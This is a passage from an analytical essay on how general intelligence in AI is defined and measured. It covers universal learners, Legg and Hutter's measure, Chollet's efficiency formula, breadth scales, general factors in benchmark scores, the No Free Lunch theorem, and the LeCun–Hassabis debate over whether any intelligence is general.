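One objection to the theorem is that an ordinary speech recogniser could get the same guarantee by adding that backup. It would spend 5% of its time on a background process that searches through all programs and takes over whenever it finds something better. By Smith's definition, no efficient system is more intelligent than this one, yet for the next billion years it would probably be able to transcribe speech and do little else. The guarantee is therefore almost useless to a buyer or researcher who wants to know what a system can do.

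Smith's definition also doesn't distinguish a fast universal learner from an impractically slow one. He proves that any two universal learners can imitate each other after an initial delay, with a tiny slowdown from then on. The delay may be very large, but it doesn't affect the long-run ranking.

Smith accepts most of this. He calls his own theorem "not terribly useful" in practice and says that the obvious versions of the learner are useless. He replies that the exponential delay is unavoidable in the worst case, so researchers should try to do better on easier cases, using aids like those above. He also compares his learner with evolution, which produced human intelligence. He estimates that simulating every organism that has ever lived would take 10⁴⁸ to 10⁵³ computer instructions. That was far more than all the computers on Earth could run, but it is tiny compared with 10⁹⁹⁹ years of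 computing, so much better searches than his must be possible.

He thought such improvements might make a "fair amount of competence" possible, perhaps after 50 years of work by a whole research community. He drafted a statement for leading researchers to sign, saying that they already knew how to build a universal artificial intelligence, but that it would perform poorly in practice. By 22 May 2006, only Smith had signed it.

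His reply is reasonable, but it means the theorem is no longer a reason to expect useful machines. If a learner with templates and a library does well, it does so because of the templates and the library, and the theorem gives no way to judge how good those are. The theorem shows that general learning is possible in principle, but also that a proof of generality is of little use without a limit on how long the learning takes.

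### Do people learn like this?

Smith goes further and conjectures that human intelligence works in essentially the same way as his learner. He cites four kinds of evidence: people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, children's thinking develops in stages, people forget, and practice improves performance along a predictable curve. The correlation between test scores is consistent with a single general-purpose learner, but it may not require one.

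The evidence from children comes mainly from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Most children under seven say that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same liquid from one to the other. Babies of 8 to 12 months who have twice found a toy under one cup sometimes look there again after watching someone hide it under a different cup. Children later replace these ideas with better ones, in much the same order in several cultures. Smith compares this to a learner that replaces its current program whenever it finds one that scores better.

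But the learner in his theorem would not develop this way. It goes through programs in a fixed order, so its next successful program might have nothing in common with the last. To fit the evidence, Smith adds a preference for improving programs that already work, built-in knowledge and rewards, and a scheduler that allows some kinds of learning only at certain ages. Many other theories also predict stages, for example because a child's brain is growing or because some ideas are easier to learn after others.

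Forgetting fits even less well. Smith describes a study in which Marigold Linton wrote down two events every day for five years and later tested herself on them. After four to five years, she had forgotten at least 65% of the events she had tested herself on only once, but after six years she had forgotten only 40% of those she had tested herself on four or more times. In another experiment, 70% of cockroaches that could wander around after training forgot it within a day, compared with 25% of those that were kept still.

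Smith's explanation is that when a learner changes its programs to suit new problems, they get worse at old ones. Neural networks do forget in roughly this way. However, the learner in his theorem keeps its old programs and the history of past problems, so it could return to an old program as soon as that program scored well again. Human forgetting is therefore evidence against the original conjecture and supports only a revised version, in which memory is limited and the brain overwrites the programs it uses least.

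On many tasks, people's improvement follows a practice curve in which the time someone takes on their *N*th attempt is proportional to *N*⁻ᵃ, where *a* is a constant. In one experiment, people pressed the buttons that matched a set of lights, and *a* was about 0.32, so doubling the amount of practice cut the time by about 20%. Across 15 experiments, *a* ranged from 0.06 to 0.81.

Smith proves that his learner would also follow a curve of this shape on certain tasks. In his example, the problems are whole numbers, and small ones are much more common than large ones. Each has a yes-or-no answer generated by a cipher. Since nobody can predict the answers, the best strategy is to memorise them. With one choice of frequencies, the learner needs four times as many problems to halve the chance that the next one is new. But any system that memorises answers, including a simple table, would show the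 same curve. The theorem is also about errors, while the human curve is about speed. Smith admits that at least two other theories of the mind produce similar curves, and suspects that there are more.

He concedes that each piece of evidence is "very weak" but argues that they add up. He counts at least 12 and supposes that each had an even chance of going against him. The chance that all 12 would agree by luck would then be 1 in 4,096, so he claims more than 99.9% confidence. This calculation assumes that the pieces are independent and that each could easily have gone the other way. The second assumption is hard to believe after so many adjustments to the conjecture. If each piece had a 90% chance of fitting whether or not the conjecture was true, all 12 would fit 28% of the time.

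Smith's figures also rule out the simplest version of his conjecture. His upper limit for the brain is about 4 × 10¹⁷ basic operations a second, or about 10²⁷ in an 80-year life. Even at one operation per program, a person could not try every program of 90 bits, which is about 11 characters of text. People learn far more complicated things than that in an afternoon, so they must start with a great deal of useful knowledge or get it from other people. Smith's revised conjecture allows for this, but it then amounts to little more than the claim that people try things, keep what works and begin with a lot built in, which is consistent with most theories of learning.

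## How generality is defined and measured

Smith's ranking ignores how long a system takes to learn, so a more useful measure would give a number, or at least a grade, to what a system can do in a limited time. One approach averages a system's performance over every possible environment, another measures how efficiently it learns new skills, and a third grades the range of things it can already do.

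### Averaging over every environment

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". One of their examples is a very simple environment in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best policy is always to guess one if the coins are fair, but a good player eventually notices if they are biased and changes its guess.

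The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. The weights are the ones Hutter's AIXI starts with. *K* is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, and each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

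The limit on total reward determines how much learning speed matters. In Smith's ranking, an agent that starts late always catches up eventually if it earns points faster. With a limit on total reward, an environment can't keep giving reward at a steady rate forever, so an agent that takes a very long time to learn misses most of the available reward. Speed is measured in rounds, though, so an agent may compute for as long as it likes between them.

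Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits, and the third is chess. Their weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | *V* at 2 bits | *V* at 5 bits | *V* at 10 bits (chess) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Crude learner | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.159 |
| Strong all-rounder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.254 |

The crude learner scores about 160 times as high as the perfect chess player. Real chess takes far more than 10 bits to describe, so its weight would be much smaller.

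Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue. They compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. This works at least a little in a huge number of environments, whereas Deep Blue can't exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess. Legg and Hutter add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

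Their measure also ranks simple learners sensibly. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The crude learner can't discover this because its table doesn't include its last action, but a version with a longer memory can. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn 16 times as much on the way down. A learner has to look two steps ahead to see that climbing earns more.

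These rankings rest on argument because nobody can calculate the scores. Legg and Hutter don't say where people would rank. They allow that a person might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain deals with information from the human senses.

### The reference machine and other objections

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter define *K* relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own programming language. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for any reasonable machine.

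A few bits can still matter a lot, because each one doubles or halves a weight. In the three-environment example, suppose a second machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits to describe and the environment that used to be simplest takes 10. The chess program now scores 0.25 and the crude learner 0.01, which reverses their ranking. Most people would rightly call building in chess cheating, but ruling it out requires deciding which tasks should count as simple, and the formula doesn't specify that.

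Another difficulty is that the simplest environments dominate the sum. In the example, a program with perfect routines for the first two environments and nothing for chess would get over 99% of the maximum score. The same is true of the full sum. Its weights add up to a finite total, so some finite list of environments must account for 99% of it. A large enough bundle of routines could therefore get close to AIXI's score. In Legg and Hutter's defence, the list might be astronomically long, and the bundle would have to work out from its observations which environment it was in, which is already a kind of learning.

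Like AIXI, the measure is uncomputable, since it depends on shortest descriptions. Legg and Hutter defend it by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no finite set of tests can establish this. If they defined randomness as passing a certain list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define the concept cleanly and then look for better tests. This is a good defence of the definition, but anyone measuring a particular system would still have to pick a sample of environments, and the result would depend on the sample.

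### Smith's proof that no test is universal

Smith thought Legg and Hutter were wrong to look for a universal intelligence test, and he proved that no test of his own kind could be one. For any such test, which we can call *U*, some entity does as well as possible on *U* in the long run and as badly as possible on some other test, *B*. The proof constructs both the entity and *B*:

1. Start with Smith's universal learner, which eventually matches any efficient competitor on *U*.
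2. Find problems that *U* will almost never set. The generator behind *U* is a particular program, so one can go through its output and choose something different each time. If the generator uses random numbers, one can run it many times and avoid whatever comes up.
3. Make *B* out of these problems, and have it give points only for an answer that is easy to avoid, such as a string of zeros.
4. Add an instruction to the learner to give some other answer whenever it recognises a problem from *B*.

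The instruction almost never applies during *U*, so the learner's score there hardly changes. It always applies during *B*, and the learner scores zero forever.

The proof is sound for tests that a computer can run, but it doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's measure, which sums over every computable environment and so leaves no gap for a *B*. Their measure avoids Smith's theorem only because nobody can run it. The learner in the proof is also very contrived, an excellent general learner with one deliberate weakness. The theorem shows that a perfect score can't guarantee generality, but a good score can still be strong evidence of it. The proof fixes the test first and then builds the entity to suit it, much as developers tune a system to a well-known benchmark. In practice, testers can make this much harder by writing new problems after the system is finished.

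### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet's 2019 paper, which argued that developers can "buy" skill, also defined intelligence in a way that bought skill doesn't count towards. On this definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some weights, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

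Priors are the part of a task's solution that the system already contained, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test differs from the practice examples. It is zero if the simplest method that fits the practice examples also works on the test.

Suppose two systems learn the same new card game and both reach a skill of 0.8. Each starts with 10 bits of relevant knowledge, but the first needs another 30 bits from practice and the second needs 190. Dividing skill by total bits gives 0.8/40 = 0.02 for the first system and 0.8/200 = 0.004 for the second. Since the difficulty is the same for both, the first is five times as efficient at learning the game, although a test of how well they play would give them the same score.

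Chollet averages over a chosen range of tasks. He recommends tasks like those people face, partly because he regards human intelligence as specialised too. This avoids some of the strangeness of averaging over all computable environments, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

Priors and experience are harder to measure than skill. Chollet defines them using shortest programs, which makes them uncomputable. Measuring them is especially hard for language models, because nobody knows how to work out how much of the solution to a new puzzle is already in a model's billions of weights. Chollet's workaround was ARC, a set of puzzles that keeps priors and experience roughly constant by assuming only basic ideas such as objects and counting and giving a few examples of each rule.

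### Grading breadth

The breadth scales are much easier to use because they don't depend on how a system got its skills. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, level 1 is mastery of one task and level 2 is mastery of closely related tasks. Waymo's self-driving car gets a 2 because it handles the various tasks of driving. A system at level 3 works across domains that call for different abilities, one at level 4 covers most areas of human thinking, and one at level 5 covers all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and the plain chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 both get a 3 for breadth, though Claude gets a higher grade for affecting the world because it can operate a computer, and a higher grade for pursuing complex goals because its reasoning is stronger.

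Morris and colleagues classify AI systems on a grid, with levels of performance as rows and narrow and general systems as columns. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so excellent coding doesn't make up for poor arithmetic. In September 2023 they judged that no public system was yet "competent" on most tasks, meaning level with the median skilled adult.

Whether a system can do "most" tasks depends on how tasks are counted. A program that translates among 50 languages has one skill if translation counts as one task, but 2,450 if each language pair counts separately in each direction. Morris and colleagues accept that clear ratings will need a standard set of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, credits their framework for treating breadth explicitly, but finds that it doesn't fully specify how percentiles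 translate into levels. It adds that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, so these decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks for each faculty to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed. The result is a profile of ten scores instead of an average, which would hide the difference if a system beat 99% of people at memory but only 20% at learning.

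### Four hard cases

The three approaches agree about a chess program but disagree about almost every other case in this table. The entries are what each definition seems to imply, and nobody has measured these cases.

| Case | Universal intelligence | Learning efficiency | Breadth scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Very low | Low, because its designers supplied most of the skill | Narrow; level 1 of 5 |
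| Four-year-old child | Unknown | High | Low compared with skilled adults |
| Text model that has already seen most tasks | Depends on how it does in simple, abstract environments | Low on familiar tasks, hard to measure on new ones | High; level 3 or above |
| Bundle of programs | Low unless it covers the simplest environments | Low, because its designers supplied the skills | Possibly level 3 or 4, but narrow if it can't learn |

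The breadth scales underrate young children. A four-year-old can't write an essay or book a flight, so it would rank below the median skilled adult on nearly every task, although it can learn a second language from its neighbours in a year or two. Legg and Hutter discuss whether a child is as intelligent as an adult and attribute the disagreement to the time allowed, since someone who needs a task done immediately wants experience, while someone who can wait wants a quick learner. Chollet's definition ranks the child high, but how high is unknown because the ranking should be lowered to account for the priors the child got from evolution.

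The text model, by contrast, can do many tasks, and a user who wants a contract translated has no reason to care that the model saw millions of translations in training. It still scores low on Chollet's ratio, because most of the solution was in the model before the task began. The low score seems to understate how useful the model is, but it also seems a fair warning that the model may do badly on tasks unlike anything in its training.

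A fixed bundle of routines could score differently on the two breadth scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what a system covers, so a bundle with enough routines could earn a high level. Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills, which a fixed bundle can't do. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, with its tools and modules, partly because developers often don't disclose the parts and partly because the human brain has modules too. They accept the drawback that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone gives it better software, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator.

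Generality, defined as the ability to learn and perform many tasks, has to be measured by both the breadth of tasks a system can perform and how quickly it learns new ones. Breadth is the relevant measure for a fixed list of jobs, but learning speed also matters when future tasks are unknown. The breadth scales require some ability to learn but provide little information about how quickly a system does so.

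### One ability or many?

A single score for generality suggests that there is a single thing to measure. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should drop this assumption. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and reject both a fixed set of core tasks and a hidden trait called intelligence that explains the scores. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three sports, another trains one for only the first two and it can't play polo, and the third looks in vain for a general "athletic intelligence" that would cover every sport. The thought experiment assumes that no such general ability exists, which is the point in dispute.

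They are right that one can measure breadth without settling that dispute, but somebody still has to choose the distribution of tasks for their definition, much as somebody has to choose a reference machine for Legg and Hutter's.

Dhar and colleagues also point out that two systems with the same average can fail in very different ways, one on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. So they propose a second measure, based on how a system's success is spread over tasks of different difficulty, in which a smaller spread counts as more general. This works for two systems with the same total success, but it gives badly misleading results when the totals differ. By their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10.

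Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people have one general ability. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. A statistician can look for such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, the standard measure of how much people's scores differ. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. Independently designed sets of tests produce nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95.

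These results don't show that a single ability causes the scores. Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation in 1916, in which each test draws on a sample of many small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the best weighted sum would account for about 64% of the variance, more than *g* usually does, although no general ability exists.

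Smith cites Spearman's *g* as part of the evidence for his conjecture about human intelligence. If everyone runs the same general program and some people run it faster, the faster ones should do better at everything, and a plot of people's scores would be long and thin. But he calls *g* only "compatible with" his conjecture, and thinks the evidence for *g* is weaker than psychologists usually claim. His theorem doesn't predict *g* either. Any two universal learners match each other in the long run, so lasting differences between people would have to come from their built-in knowledge or from how far their searches have got, and those could easily vary from one subject area to another.

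### The general factor in AI scores

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and this pattern is even stronger than it is in people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks. A single weighted sum of the scores accounted for about half of their variance, with fairly similar positive weights on tests of science, programming, mathematics and other skills. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

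Other studies also find one dominant factor, though they don't agree on its size:

- *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor fitted a set of leaderboard scores, with some leftover patterns. For example, models that did well on a test of common sense tended to do worse than expected on a test of whether they repeat popular falsehoods.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.
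- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two older analyses. One, with 29 models, found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The other found a general factor with 65.6% of the variance.

Krakauer analyzed 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks. For those 19, one factor accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which could produce this result even if the skills were otherwise unrelated. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, so general progress explains only part of the result.

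Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from early 2023 to March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

The negative correlations that Krakauer interprets as hidden specialisation are weaker evidence than they look, because they partly result from arithmetic. After he removes the general factor, the remaining scores on different benchmarks mostly correlate negatively, with an average correlation of −0.24. But the general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero, and vary by similar amounts, have an average correlation of about −0.25.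 The differences between pairs may still be meaningful, since the two hardest tests of reasoning kept a positive correlation of 0.59.

Epoch AI also found a small second dimension, which it called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. High scorers tend to be good at multi-step computer-use tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The dimension was statistically borderline, but it matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

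Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies everything, so improving it makes a model better at every task. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Shared training text and large budgets could also raise a model's scores on every task. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

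A strong general factor describes a group of systems and is weak evidence of how general any one of them is. Ten chess programs that differed only in speed would probably show a strong general factor across ten kinds of chess puzzle, though none of them could play draughts. To test whether the general factor in AI models reflects a shared underlying ability or is merely contingent, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data and checking whether models with high general scores do better on it. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. If the general factor is contingent, models can still become very broad, but developers will have to work on each improvement separately.

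## Whether any intelligence is general, and whether it needs to be

Generality would be a poor goal for AI if nothing can be general, or if narrow systems can do all the useful work. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues for something close to both. He says that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists, and that AI developers should build specialists on purpose.

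### The No Free Lunch theorem

People who doubt that anything can be general often cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. It concerns a learner that has seen the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the rest. An unknown function, meaning a rule that gives each input one label, determines the correct answers. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter give a simple version:

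If every possible function is equally likely, every learner's expected error rate on unseen inputs is (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of possible labels.

With two labels, such as yes and no, the error rate is 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin.

A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a learner knows whether a shop opened on Monday and Tuesday and must guess whether it will open on Wednesday. There are 2³ = 8 possible functions. One learner guesses that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, and another guesses the opposite.

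| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | right | wrong |
| open | open | closed | wrong | right |
| open | closed | open | wrong | right |
| open | closed | closed | right | wrong |
| closed | open | open | right | wrong |
| closed | open | closed | wrong | right |
| closed | closed | open | wrong | right |
| closed | closed | closed | right | wrong |

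Each learner is right in four cases out of eight, and no other learner can do better. The eight functions form four pairs, and the two functions in each pair agree on Monday and Tuesday but differ on Wednesday. A learner sees the same data for both functions in a pair, so it makes the same guess for both and is right about exactly one. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a learner that says "open" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* for one function and 1 − *p* for the other, which averages 1/2. The same argument works for any number of inputs.

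Combining many learners doesn't help either. Yampolskiy claims in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) that the theorem would not apply to an AI that could choose among many algorithms. But a system that looks at Monday and Tuesday, picks an algorithm and uses that algorithm's guess is itself a learner, and it gets four of the eight cases right, like the others.

The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't contradict Smith's proof that a universal learner exists. The theorem is about guesses after a fixed number of examples, averaged over functions that mostly have no pattern for any program to find, while Smith's learner has unlimited time to catch up.

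### Why the real world is different

Shops that open on Monday and Tuesday usually open on Wednesday, so the eight functions are not equally likely. Suppose "always open" and "always closed" each have a probability of 0.3, and the other six functions share the remaining 0.4 equally. The learner that guesses "same as Tuesday" is then right 73% of the time, and the learner that guesses the opposite is right 27% of the time.

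Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the same objection with the sky. If people had seen a blue sky every day for 1,000 years, the assumption that all functions are equally likely would still make a green sky tomorrow as probable as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, conclude that the assumption amounts to supposing that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners perform equally well under it.

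Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe Wolpert's reply that, without evidence about the world, the true probabilities could just as well favour a silly algorithm as a sensible one, so anyone who prefers an algorithm has to justify the preference. They answer that Wolpert owes a justification too, because he has given no good reason to treat all functions as equally likely. That seems logically right to me, and the practical consequence is the same on either view. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how well it is "aligned" with the real world.

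Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker result that needs no assumption about probabilities. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. Every good learner therefore has a prior that suits some situations better than others. This leaves open how wide a range of real tasks one prior can suit.

A single learner may do well on a very wide range of real tasks. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that short programs can describe most real data, but hardly any random data has a description much shorter than itself. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter is at most about 1 in 500,000. So a learner that prefers simple patterns has an advantage on many kinds of real tasks.

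They tested this by training networks designed for photographs on tables of data, including records of airline delays, rearranged into images. The tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph, but the networks still generalised to new rows. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences, even before any training, and this effect was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3.

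These results undermine the idea that every field needs its own learning algorithm, but they don't show that one prior suits everything. Researchers tend to collect data where they expect a pattern, so the datasets they study are probably more regular than the world as a whole. Smith's ciphers are an exception, since they have short descriptions but are extremely hard to learn from examples.

### The case that people are specialists

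Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence isn't general. They say that people who call humans general usually mean either that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things or that some human can become an expert at anything. They consider both claims circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it.

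The main example in one argument that human intelligence is not general is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. He is brilliant compared with other people, but ordinary computers now play much better, and writing a program that beats him isn't especially hard. On this view, humans are bad at chess and Carlsen is just much less bad. Evolution made people good at walking, seeing and planning because these skills helped them survive. That is also why the skills feel easy to people, though they are hard for machines. Other animals have abilities that people lack, such as finding their way by echoes.

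Chollet has collected subtler human failures, which Yampolskiy quotes. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a program that always went to the farthest remaining point. People are also nearly helpless with shapes in four dimensions.

LeCun's favourite example is eyesight. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in a newborn baby and inserted a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is certain the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has tried this, and the ferrets that learned to see with their auditory cortex don't test his claim, because their nerves were redirected rather than scrambled. He is probably right, because the visual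 system relies on a prior that neighbouring points in an image belong together, and scrambling the fibres would make that prior useless.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. If each of LeCun's million fibres is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and a yes-or-no function has to give an answer for every one. Listing those answers for a typical function would take about 10^301,030 bits, while a generous guess at the brain's capacity is 10^16 bits.

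This limit applies to people, but it also applies to every other physical object. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could store a typical function of this kind either. If being general means handling all possible functions, nothing is general. That standard can't distinguish a person from a thermostat, so it does little to explain what people mean when they call a person more general than a chess program.

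### LeCun and Hassabis

This disagreement became public in December 2025, when LeCun discussed on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* (*EP20*, 15 December) why he was leaving Meta to build a different kind of AI. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He also said that people "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

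Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". He accepted that any finite system must be somewhat specialised to what it is learning, which is the practical lesson of No Free Lunch. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain and today's large AI models come close to this. He also found people's invention of chess more remarkable than their imperfect play, since their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

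Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues replied in a paper that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They wrote that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, it has limited memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They have the stronger argument here. A 1980s home computer could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent. Being able to run any program is also much easier than finding the right one, as Friedberg's experiment showed. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is much stronger because it concerns what people have actually learned to do with finite brains.

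Otherwise, LeCun and Hassabis mostly disagree about the word "general". Both accept that people can't learn everything, that every finite learner has to specialise to some degree, and that humans can learn an impressive range of things. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both thought large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis considered the systems of the time "nowhere near" it.

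### General without being universal

The word "general" usually allows for exceptions. In *Response to Blake Richards*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example "in general, Boston has nice weather", which is still true if it snows in March.

Chollet separates three ranges of tasks. The widest is every possible task, as in the No Free Lunch theorem. The next is every task that something in our universe could practically tackle, and he calls the ability to handle those "universality". The narrowest is the range of tasks within human experience. He calls the ability to handle those "generality" and accepts that it is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms. I think it's just a definition with a stated scope, although the scope leaves out valuable tasks that people can't do.

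In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that generality comes in degrees and should be assessed by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. Humans did not evolve instincts for building aircraft or submarines, but they learned to build them and now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. Mice can learn too, but only much simpler things.

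Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route from her house to each shop she uses, while Beth studies a map. Alice may drive her usual routes faster, but Beth can reach places she has never been and avoid traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal theory of generality and can't say exactly what makes some learning more like Beth's. Even so, their answer deals with most of LeCun's objection. Carlsen's losses to a computer show that human learning has limits, but people can have those limits and still be far more general than the computer that beats him.

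Goldfeder and colleagues reach nearly the same position. They want to replace artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to beat humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Such a system would be more general, in the ordinary sense of the word, than any person. They don't specify which tasks count as useful, so their definition also needs somebody to choose the tasks.

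Their technical objection to broader definitions is weaker. They argue that a system with finite energy that spreads it over infinitely many tasks will have almost none left for each. That would be true if every task needed its own equal share, but tasks overlap, and learning to read helps with both law and cookery. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't need equal shares either, since it gives most of its weight to the simplest environments.

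### Can specialists do the work?

Even if a general system is possible, it might not be worth building. Goldfeder and colleagues think that with a fixed budget, a system that concentrates on one task will usually beat one that also has to learn unrelated tasks. They cite negative transfer, in which training on several tasks makes a model worse at some of them because the tasks compete for its capacity. They also cite AlphaFold, which made major progress on protein structure by concentrating on that one problem.

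They distinguish this from the belief that engineers should build in a lot of expert knowledge. As computing grows, they expect developers to need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but they still expect the model to do better if it trains only on proteins.

Goldfeder and colleagues' claim is difficult to test because they allow an exception. They say a broad system could match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different questions to different parts of the network. Many large language models work this way. If such a model beats a specialist, Goldfeder and colleagues can count the result as support for specialisation, even though the person using the model has one system that does many things.

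Eric Drexler proposed a different route in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job with bounded time and resources. One service would develop new ones. If a museum wanted to identify the beetles in its storerooms and no service could do it, the development service could gather labelled photographs, train a classifier, test it and add it to the collection. The collection could then handle almost any task without containing a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals, which Drexler considered an advantage for safety.

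Unlike the bundle of narrow programs, Drexler's collection includes a component that writes new routines. His proposal therefore still needs generality, but it puts it in the process that develops services, so the museum's beetle classifier can remain entirely narrow.

Byrnes makes a similar point in reply to Blake Richards, a neuroscientist who doubted that any one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, develop new materials and chat about a visit from your grandmother. Byrnes asks what would change if the system only had to *build* something that does each of these. He imagines giving 30 years, a laboratory and all the relevant literature to the young John von Neumann, one of the most versatile mathematicians of the 20th century. It doesn't seem absurd that von Neumann could have built a good protein-folding program, a robot traffic guard or a materials factory. These tasks have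 little in common, but working out what kind of system would do each one, and then building it, takes much the same skills.

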